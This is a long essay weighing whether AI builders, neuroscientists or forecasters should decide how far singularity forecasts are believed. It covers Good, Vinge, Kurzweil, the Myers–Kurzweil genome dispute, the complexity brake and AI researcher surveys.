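# Whose expertise should decide how far singularity forecasts are believed: AI builders, neuroscientists or forecasters

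## What singularity forecasts claim and who is said to be fit to judge them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress outruns human control or prediction. People who forecast it usually expect computers to reach human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and then go well beyond it. Some give dates. The best-known early forecasts came from a statistician, a mathematician who wrote science fiction and an inventor, and critics have often attacked the forecasters rather than the forecasts. They argue that a futurist, someone who publishes long-range predictions about technology, isn't qualified to say when machines will out-think people, and that the public should wait to hear from those who build AI systems or study the brain. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what the forecasts claim, because people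 use "singularity" to mean several different events.

### Three definitions of one word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

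In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) focused less on the loop than on what people could know beyond it. He defined the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, when "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that a person and a computer form one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because a friend had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years.

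The third definition, which most critics have in mind, is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines rather than fall behind them. He also insists that growth stays finite throughout and looks like a rupture only to people without enhancement. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test (holding a text conversation that nobody can tell from a human's) by the end of the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept to 2029 for the test, which he treats as the mark of human-level AI, and to about 2045 for the singularity.

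AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 prediction, gives Kurzweil's reasons for the sixteen years between the two dates. He passed over the early 2030s because machines would not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. He settled on the mid-2040s because he expected the computing capacity produced each year by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The later date therefore depends on both a trend and a judgement about how much expansion is enough, so two people who accept the same trend could date the singularity a decade apart.

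Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, sorted these ideas into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that their mild forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. Someone who describes the world of 2099 by extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, because they are claiming to know what a superior mind will do. They also contradict Good, because progress would by then run at machine speed and no longer follow the old trend. If a neuroscientist showed that Kurzweil's schedule for reverse-engineering the brain was hopeless, that would do little to weaken the case for Good's loop, which could start from any machine good enough at designing machines. And if Vinge's strong claim is right, no profession has expertise about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

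The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished loose, strict and moderate senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. The strict sense involves actual infinities and comes from an argument about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range fairly quickly. He keeps the word for the moderate sense, which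 is Good's intelligence explosion with or without the speed-up.

### The credential argument

Laid out as premises, the complaint against futurists looks like this:

1. A singularity forecast is a claim about intelligence.
2. AI builders (people who research, design or train AI systems) and neuroscientists study intelligence, and futurists do not.
3. People who study a thing should be believed about it.
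4. So the verdict of AI builders and neuroscientists settles how credible the forecast is.

Hardly anyone can check a claim about neural circuits or machine learning at first hand. Most people hold most of their scientific beliefs by deference, meaning they adopt someone's judgement because of who that person is. If deference is reasonable about vaccines or bridges, it should also be reasonable about singularity forecasts, unless there is some special reason it isn't.

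Premise 1 is only partly true. Kurzweil's forecast includes claims about the price of computing, the resolution of brain scanners and the speed at which people adopt new technology, and a career spent on intelligence gives no particular authority on those. Premise 3 is weak because someone may know how a thing works today and still misjudge how fast it will change. Kurzweil made this argument in reply to his critics. He wrote that many scientists and engineers suffer from "scientist's pessimism": they are so absorbed in the difficulties of the current problem that they overlook the better tools each new generation will bring. His example is the human genome. In 1990, he wrote, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years, and a century seemed more natural to them. Their current pace would have been far too slow,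 but a yearly output that starts at one ten-thousandth and doubles every year covers the whole genome in about fourteen years. Kurzweil chose this example himself, and specialists' doubts have also proved right, but it does show that close knowledge of a subject can bias a forecast in a particular direction, which premise 3 leaves out.

The conclusion also comes in three strengths, which people tend to confuse. On the weakest reading, the specialists' view is one piece of evidence about the forecast, to be weighed with the rest. On a stronger reading, nobody else should believe the forecast if the specialists reject it, but their approval is not enough to establish it. On the strongest reading, only their view counts, whether for or against the forecast.

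The weak reading requires only that specialists do somewhat better than chance at telling good forecasts from bad. The stronger readings require much more, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 30% chance before hearing from any specialist, and specialists reject 80% of the forecasts that later fail but 40% of those that later come true. By Bayes' rule, the reader should lower the chance to about 18% if specialists reject the forecast and raise it to about 56% if they approve it. Either change is substantial but leaves the reader uncertain. For a rejection to work as a veto, specialists would have to reject almost no forecast that comes true. For their view alone to decide, they would also have to approve almost none that fails, and nothing outside their view could add information. Their track record would have to show this, because a job title does not establish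 it.

### Who counts as a futurist

Premise 2 assumes that one can tell the groups apart, which is hard. Kurzweil is an engineer whose inventions include systems for recognising text and speech, and his 2024 book describes him as a principal researcher at Google. The expert readers of the scientific content in his 2005 book included the AI researcher Hans Moravec and the brain scientist Tomaso Poggio. Good's paper offered a theory of the brain that modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as "cell assemblies". Good held that designing an ultraintelligent machine required more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

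Some AI builders have also studied the mind. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, worked in cognitive science. Either man could be classed as an AI builder or as someone who studies minds.

A defender of the argument might define a futurist as anyone who makes long-range forecasts, whatever else that person does. This definition disqualifies Kurzweil, but it also disqualifies any AI builder or neuroscientist who offers a date, which leaves no qualified judges. The alternative is to accept anyone who has done enough technical work. Kurzweil then has a fair claim to qualify, and the defender can no longer dismiss his forecast on the basis of his profession.

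The specialist opinions that people cite have also changed. Between about 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, and 2015, people mostly cited specialists against futurists. Chalmers, writing in 2010, had the sense that most neuroscientists found estimates like Kurzweil's overoptimistic. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of danger from machine intelligence, reported that many prominent AI researchers thought his basic views implausible or a distraction. One of them, Oren Etzioni, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". By 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, were saying that the singularity had begun. They are different people from the doubters of 2015 and have different incentives. Bostrom's warning was also more about danger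 than dates, so the contrast does not prove that a profession changed its mind. Still, anyone who used the credential argument to dismiss the singularity in 2015 now has to explain why the same premises do not require them to take it seriously, or say which builders count.

### Five questions inside one forecast

Part of the trouble is that "the forecast" is several claims, and a verdict on one of them may be worth little on the next. Chalmers broke the reasoning into steps: there will be AI at least equal to an average human, it will lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He attached a rough time to each step ("within centuries" for the first, "within decades" for the other two) and a proviso that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The point of writing it out, he explained, is to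 see what an opponent has to deny. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, likewise reviewed the evidence separately for human-level AI before 2100, for an explosion after it, and for the good or ruinous consequences. For judging witnesses, a slightly finer division is more useful:

1. Can machines match human intelligence at all?
2. By what route would they do it: by copying the brain, by engineering that owes the brain little, or by enhancing people?
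3. When will they do it?
4. Will self-improvement compound, so that each advance brings on further ones?
5. What happens to society if it does?

A person can answer these questions independently. Chalmers accepted that machines could match humans and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He gave little weight to dates based on hardware trends because he thought the bottleneck was software, not hardware. He therefore agreed with Kurzweil on question 1 and disagreed with him on question 3.

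Question 4 depends on a threshold. On Yudkowsky's account for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the explosion happens if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average stayed at 0.9, a single improvement would lead to a chain of about ten in all and then stop. At 1.1, the chain would on average keep growing until it met some physical limit. Knowing how neurons fire doesn't show whether the average is above or below 1. Experience of AI research might, since the average describes how much further progress research gets from its own results, but past experience comes from research done by people.

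The questions overlap in places, and there a specialist's opinion on one is relevant to another. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power, while a minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, the hardware might be short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. How much a neuron can compute is a question for neuroscience, and the answer greatly changes the date for a forecaster who reasons from hardware, as Vinge did.

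Kurzweil's forecast has come to depend less on brain science. In 2005 he derived his date for human-level AI, 2029, from progress in scanning and modelling the brain, with good software models of human intelligence due by the mid-2020s. A neuroscientist who thought that timetable absurd therefore had a direct objection to the date. By 2024 Kurzweil was citing large language models, which learn from great quantities of text, as encouraging steps towards general intelligence, but he had kept the same date. Even a sound objection to the route he described in 2005 may therefore have been of little help to the public in judging the 2029 forecast.

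There are four competing positions on whom to believe about these questions. The first is to give neuroscientists the final say, on the ground that the brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence and they know best how much of it remains unexplained. The second is to give it to AI builders, who see firsthand what their systems can do and what obstructs the next step. The third is that prediction is a skill in its own right, so it is better to rely on people with a measured record of accuracy, such as the superforecasters identified in tournaments, or on methods that extrapolate long trends. The fourth is to take the five questions separately and weigh each person's view by their reasons and record on that question, whatever their profession.

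## The case for letting neuroscientists judge

Since the human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, a forecast of when machines will equal it depends on how far engineers have got and how far they still have to go. Futurists can judge the progress so far from published trends in computing. Judging what remains requires knowing what brains do and how much of it is still unexplained, and neuroscientists, who study the nervous system, know most about that. Their judgement can be useful even though they don't know how the brain works. If they keep finding new complexity in it, they can't say how much more there is, but they can warn that a forecast based on an earlier, simpler picture of the brain is too early.

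*Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), by Koch and Tononi, two neuroscientists who have spent much of their careers on consciousness, gives an example of the knowledge a neuroscientist can bring to these forecasts. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and by 1986 scientists had used electron microscopes to map all of its wiring, including roughly 6,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. More than two decades later, there was still no working model of how the worm's nervous system functions. Someone who looked only at computing power would have had no reason to expect this difficulty. Koch and Tononi put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and a couple of hundred trillion synapses, which is more than 300 million times as many neurons and about 30 billion times as many synapses as the worm has. The strengths of the brain's connections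 also keep changing.

The example counts directly against a timetable like Kurzweil's of 2005, which relied on scanning and modelling the brain, but less against forecasts of machines built in other ways. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI is hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where simple ones would work.

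### Complaints about standing

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, which introduced IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, the journalist Glenn Zorpette was puzzled that the science press treated singularity stories with respect. He put it down to the "impressive attainments" of some of the people promoting them, "albeit usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology". The remark is fair about the people he had in mind, who promised mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and organ repair by tiny machines, because a career in software gives nobody authority on repairing a liver. It removes a presumption in the promoters' favour but doesn't show that they are wrong. Zorpette gave separate reasons for thinking they were, including that their predicted dates fell conveniently within their own lifetimes.

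The magazine also didn't leave the verdict to brain scientists. Zorpette invited people whose achievements and writings on the relevant subjects had impressed the editors and who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly taken a side on the singularity. Koch and Tononi were the only contributors he introduced as neuroscientists. The others included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the economist Robin Hanson, a nanotechnology researcher, a philosopher and a semiconductor researcher, and John Horgan, a science writer, wrote the article on how the mind resists explanation. Choosing people with no declared position was a sensible way to limit partisanship, but a panel picked this way can't show what neuroscientists in general believe.

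According to the abstract of Horgan's article *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), specialists in real rather than artificial brains found the singularity claims naive. Horgan cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that every brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan added that singularity enthusiasts tend to be computer specialists. If that disqualifies them, it disqualifies many AI builders too. Horgan's version of the credential argument would then leave only neuroscientists as judges, whereas the usual version also accepts AI builders.

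Another science writer, Carl Zimmer, attended a singularity conference and then visited researchers working on the technologies that Kurzweil regards as stepping stones. He wrote in Scientific American that none of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously. Their objection, as he summarized it, was that nobody would achieve "cybernetic immortality" in the next few decades. Neither writer was reporting a survey, but their accounts are good evidence that doubt was common among brain researchers around 2010. They are weaker evidence about what exactly the researchers doubted, because uploading a person is much harder than building an intelligent machine.

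Gerald Loeb, a physician and professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, later made the bluntest complaint. His essay *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015) attributed the forecasts to "a gaggle of industrialists and philosophers who don't actually work in neuroscience". The essay relies little on this jibe and goes on to give a reason that anyone could assess without knowing who wrote it.

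### A million lines of code

The best-known quarrel between a biologist and a futurist over the brain began in 2010, when Kurzweil spoke at a conference called the Singularity Summit. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, covered the talk for Wired. Kurzweil wanted to show that the brain is simpler than people suppose. Its design, he said, is in the genome, and the genome is small:

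1. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetition, so lossless compression brings it down to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

Terry Sejnowski, who heads the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

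Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the first premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He wrote that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so a programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development to produce a brain. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would shrink to about 12 bytes on Kurzweil's scale. Its effect depends on several other proteins and on a pathway that regulates how cells multiply. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest, and could not have learned it from the sequence.

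Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and fully describe its functions. He was right. But he had also named protein folding as an unsolved first step, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods.

Kurzweil complained that he had been misreported. He said he had allowed two decades, not one, for understanding the brain's basic principles. He also said he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by decoding DNA, and had offered the genome figure only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers quoted the complaint and answered it in a second post.

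He was right on both counts. On 18 August, the link to the story in the MetaFilter thread *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) already gave the date as 2030. Ganapati's report also quoted Kurzweil as saying that the real objective was to understand the brain's "principle of operation", and that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Much of Myers's first post therefore attacks a plan that Kurzweil didn't have. The date mattered less, as Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that he didn't care whether it was one decade or two, because Kurzweil had given no reason for either.

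The dispute over whether the genome limits the brain's complexity is harder to judge. Myers argued that a process can add information to the seed it starts from. This is true when the information comes from outside, as with sights, sounds and chance events in growing tissue, but not when each step follows from the seed by fixed rules. A short program can draw an extremely intricate picture, but the program is itself a short description of that picture. Kurzweil's figure could therefore be a reasonable estimate of the inherited part of the brain's design, if the programmer already had a working model of cell chemistry. Myers's protein example shows why no programmer does. His other comparison was weaker. He pointed out that the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't reveal how much code went into the games and operating systems that run on it. But that software corresponds to what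 a brain learns, which Kurzweil had already said was additional to his estimate.

In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella raised another objection to Kurzweil's claim that the genome constrains the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replied that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil had also argued from repetition, saying that a module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex one about a billion times in the cortex. Novella accepted that the modules repeat but pointed out that each copy has its own pattern of connections, so a description of one module followed by "repeat a billion times" would leave out much of what matters. He agreed more with Myers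 than with Kurzweil, though he thought Myers was too harsh.

For the forecast, the size of the program matters less than either man's supporters assumed. A file of 25 million bytes has 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of that length, and knowing that the right one is short isn't enough to estimate how long it will take to find. Myers's best point, a related one from his second post, was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know or how fast they are learning it, so "exponential" growth had no starting value or end point. Kurzweil's genome calculation did not answer this objection. Myers had no such measure either, and based his expectation of "a long hard slog" on his familiarity with the field.

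The exchange also counts against settling such disputes by job title. Sejnowski had the clearest credentials in brain science of the three, and he supported Kurzweil's estimate. Deferring to the neuroscientist would have decided the matter for Kurzweil on the calculation where his case was weakest.

### Why data may outrun understanding

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), David Linden disputed Kurzweil's assumption that understanding grows as fast as data. Linden, a professor of neuroscience at Johns Hopkins, had by then studied the cellular basis of memory for 28 years. He agreed that computers, microscopes, brain scanners and DNA sequencers improve exponentially, and that the mind has no component outside the nervous system, but he thought understanding had grown roughly linearly.

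Linden's main example was the human genome, which Kurzweil had used as a leading example of exponential progress. When scientists had the full sequence, none of them could tell from it how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. One of the real advances of those years was the discovery of how chemical changes to DNA can silence genes, and Linden credited it to slow, small-scale science rather than to huge data sets. Researchers also found the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, a wonderful tool, but in his view it had given them few "Eureka!" moments.

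Linden's objection to Kurzweil's nanobots was stronger still. Kurzweil expected machines seven microns across to be moving through people's brains by the late 2020s, reading and stimulating neurons. Linden compared such a machine to a Volkswagen Beetle trying to cross a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables running through the gaps. The machine would also need a power source and some way to escape the cells that attack foreign bodies. Neuroscientists directly observe how closely brain cells sit together, so a layman has good reason to trust them on this point.

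Linden's claim that understanding grows linearly, by contrast, is an experienced observer's impression, supported by a few episodes from genetics and brain mapping. He gave no unit for measuring insight. He also believed that "the vast majority of brain researchers" shared his doubts about Kurzweil's timetable, but he offered no count. Others who have spent time in the field have shared his impression. After talking to the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, whose team images brain tissue with a 61-beam electron microscope, a later writer in Nautilus feared a future of "big data and small comprehension".

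Paul Allen and Mark Greaves proposed a reason why understanding might lag. In October 2011 Allen and Greaves, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 roughly as follows:

1. Running today's software on faster machines will not bring about a singularity, so someone must write much smarter software.
2. To write it, people first need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and they have hardly begun to acquire one.
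3. Such understanding arrives irregularly. Breakthroughs don't come on schedule, and new theories sometimes reopen questions that scientists thought they had settled.
4. It also gets harder to acquire. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more elaborate their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
5. Understanding of the brain will therefore not accelerate in the way that a singularity by 2045 requires.

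AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs Allen and Greaves's argument step by step and includes two ways around the second step: duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought both unlikely by 2045, because a duplicate would still need a good account of how the brain's parts behave, and they saw no sign that AI research was speeding up exponentially.

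Some invented figures show how the brake would work. Suppose that research capacity doubles every two years and that each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. Scientists then reach a new level about every two years. If each level takes four times as much work as the last, they reach one every four years. Either way, exponentially growing effort produces only steady progress, the pattern Linden thought he saw. The brake can therefore undermine an exponential forecast without stopping research. But the arrival date depends on how many levels remain, which nobody knows.

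Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*, which began by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only an essay from 2001. The substance of the reply appears in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides at length and judges Allen's view more realistic. Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially, was not a physical law and was not guaranteed to continue. Kurzweil compared it with thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He agreed that particular technologies reach their limits. As engineers reached the limits of shrinking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the pressure to find a replacement grew. He also repeated that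 the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome and that most of the brain's structure is redundant.

The thermodynamic comparison suits the price of computing, for which Kurzweil had long series of measurements. He had nothing similar for understanding of the brain, which Allen and Greaves said would be slow. The genome argument had the same faults as in 2010. He answered their second step better, writing that he wanted biologically inspired methods to speed up AI and was not proposing to simulate an entire brain from the bottom up. He also pointed out that much of AI had so far advanced with little idea of how brains do the same jobs. If AI can keep progressing this way, the complexity brake may slow it much less than it slows neuroscience.

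AI Impacts concluded that Allen's essay didn't contain enough support to settle how fast either field would move, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had founded and funded the institute that produced the brain atlas, but he wasn't a neuroscientist. Greaves was a computer scientist. Anyone who accepts the complexity brake therefore has to accept it for its reasons rather than their credentials. Critics who dismiss Kurzweil for lacking a degree in brain science can't cite Allen and Greaves as qualified opponents.

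Loeb argued in 2015 that the goal of matching the brain moves further away as neuroscientists learn more about it. He compared AI to space travel. Rockets improved quickly in the twentieth century, but astronomers enlarged the known universe even faster. Similarly, engineers may soon fit as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have meanwhile learned that a neuron processes information in a far more complex way than a transistor. Loeb concluded that the singularity could be near only if discoveries about the nervous system were about to come "to a crashing halt".

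This goes too far, because the brain was as complicated before 2015 as after it. A discovery about neurons can show that an earlier estimate was too low, but it counts against a particular machine only if that machine needs the feature discovered. Loeb partly conceded this. He expected dense networks of simple, "1950s style" artificial neurons to be hugely disruptive and probably to make whole professions obsolete, even if engineers added nothing more. His view of what AI would do to society was therefore fairly close to that of the people he was mocking. He also wrote that nobody can anticipate what technology a copy of human intelligence would need or how long it would take, which is a reason to distrust a confident late date as well as an early one.

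### Neuroscientists against one another

Deferring to neuroscientists is harder because they disagree about much of this. The most sweeping rejection came from Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University, a pioneer of connecting brains to machines. Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), an edited excerpt from a news article, quotes him calling the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and saying that "no engineering can reproduce" the brain. He expected people to absorb machines instead. In mathematics, "not computable" means that no step-by-step procedure could produce the right answers, however long it ran. If this is true of the brain, forecasts of a working digital copy are wrong whatever date they give.

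According to the same excerpt, many scientists think a computer could in theory equal the brain, given enough power and an understanding of how the brain works. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* outlines an interview about the longer case, which draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems and includes 23 scientific predictions to test the theory. The predictions are to its credit, but what a computer can calculate is a question for mathematics and physics, and a lifetime of recording from neurons gives Nicolelis no special authority there. A machine could also match human abilities without reproducing a brain, as a calculator already does with sums.

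Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the Blue Brain project, took nearly the opposite view. In 2009 he said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years", a remark quoted in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010), subtitled "Sooner than you think". Ten years later, nobody had built a human brain in a computer. Noema reported that Nicolelis particularly criticized Markram's larger follow-up, the Human Brain Project. Trusting neuroscientists in 2013 would therefore not have settled the forecast, because their answers included both a decade and never.

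Sejnowski's article helps to explain the spread. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam". Both men ran large networks of model neurons, but Modha's neurons were little more than cell bodies that fired simplified pulses, while Markram's had branching connections and ion channels, the tiny gates that control a nerve cell's electrical state. Neither network had senses or muscles, and both produced activity that looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a waking cat's. The two men disagreed about how much detail a model can leave out and still do what a brain does, and neither team could show the answer. Sejnowski observed that physicists and engineers tend to see the simplicity in a neuron, while biologists tend to see its complexity.

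If he is right, training affects how far away a specialist thinks the goal is. Biologists may overestimate the distance by counting details that turn out not to matter, while engineers may underestimate it by discarding details that do. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), Novella, who also knows the brain professionally, thought scientists would very likely achieve the goal within the century. Two years later he still expected success but called it "utter folly" to predict how long the work would take while nobody knew how complex the problem was.

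Koch and Tononi held that consciousness depends only on mathematics, logic and the laws of nature, so a machine could in principle be conscious, and they thought one eventually would be. On their theory, the level of consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a single whole. A digital camera with a million light sensors can enter an immense number of states, but it isn't conscious, because each sensor works independently of the others. Koch and Tononi were not optimistic, however, that modelling the brain would provide the insights needed to build a conscious machine in the next few decades. They thought it more plausible to start from a simplified, mammal-like architecture and evolve it.

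Koch and Tononi also proposed a test in which a machine is shown a photograph, such as one of a robbery in a liquor store, and asked what is happening. To pass as conscious at the human level, it would have to do as well as a person on any scene. In 2008 no program came close. Commercial AI models now describe such photographs fluently, and their makers achieved this by training networks on large quantities of images and text, without a working model of a mammal's brain. Whether these models can match people on every scene is still an open question. But Koch and Tononi had considered image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI, and AI builders made much of the progress on it without waiting for advances in neuroscience.

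Koch's later work separates intelligence from consciousness, which arguments about the singularity often run together. Communications of the ACM gives the subtitle of his 2019 book as *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*, which sounds like a retreat from his 2008 position. The two positions may be compatible, since a machine with the right physical organisation might be conscious even if running a program is never enough. Koch (2019) also discussed machine experience in *Proust among the Machines*, under a headline note that computers could approach human-level intelligence "within our lifetimes". He had earlier warned against expecting a conscious machine soon, but he now treated intelligent machines as a near prospect and asked only whether they would feel anything. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to feel anything, but Kurzweil's promise that people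 will live on as software does depend on consciousness, so Koch's doubts apply fully to it.

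## The case for letting AI builders judge

If engineers can build intelligent machines without a theory of the brain, AI builders have a better claim than neuroscientists to know how much work remains. Researchers publish mainly the ideas that work, so people inside the field know of failures that never appear in print. Builders at the leading companies also use new systems months before the public does, and they can measure how much those systems speed up their own research. They can often tell whether an obstacle needs more money and labour or a new idea.

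In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, tried to draw that last distinction for AI development. He wrote that most progress comes from taking a system that works, enlarging something such as its data or computing power, fixing what breaks and enlarging it again. Ideas that change the field come only occasionally, as with the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He thought AI could already do much of the engineering, perhaps all of it, but had not yet invented radical new ideas. How soon AI can take over its own development therefore depends partly on how much of the work is engineering and how much is invention. People who have done the work are better placed to estimate those shares than people who have only tracked AI's results.

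Public data are a poor substitute for a company's internal data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing evidence comes from benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do), which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may also widen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Outsiders would then be judging the pace of progress from outdated systems.

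The case for letting AI builders judge is strongest for staff at a few companies and for forecasts about the next year or two. Most AI researchers have never seen an unreleased system, but the only systematic evidence about what builders think comes mostly from these researchers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, the survey team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. The team paid participants and described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, to make people with strong views about AI's dangers less likely to volunteer.

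The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than matching an average person. Respondents were asked to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | Response rate | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
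|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The researchers thought that staff at the leading AI companies, who have the best claim to inside knowledge, were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

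To get the dates in the table, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each person gave, then averaged the curves. The result can be a year that hardly anyone chose. If one person is certain of 2030 and another of 2100, the averaged curve stays at 50% for the seventy years between. The wording of the question also matters. People asked about automating every occupation gave a much later date, 2116 in the 2023 round.

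Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, which is closer to what builders know at first hand. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years still to go, close to the 24 years from the direct question. The agreement is weaker support from independent experience than it appears, because many respondents were extrapolating from a single boom. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint on the 2023 round, put the median time that respondents had worked in their area at five years.

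The surveys also asked about Good's intelligence explosion. Respondents judged the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about as likely as not, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The median answer was an even chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those seven years, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier. Seeing AI improve had evidently changed researchers' minds about when machines would match people, but they had learned little from it about whether self-improvement would compound.

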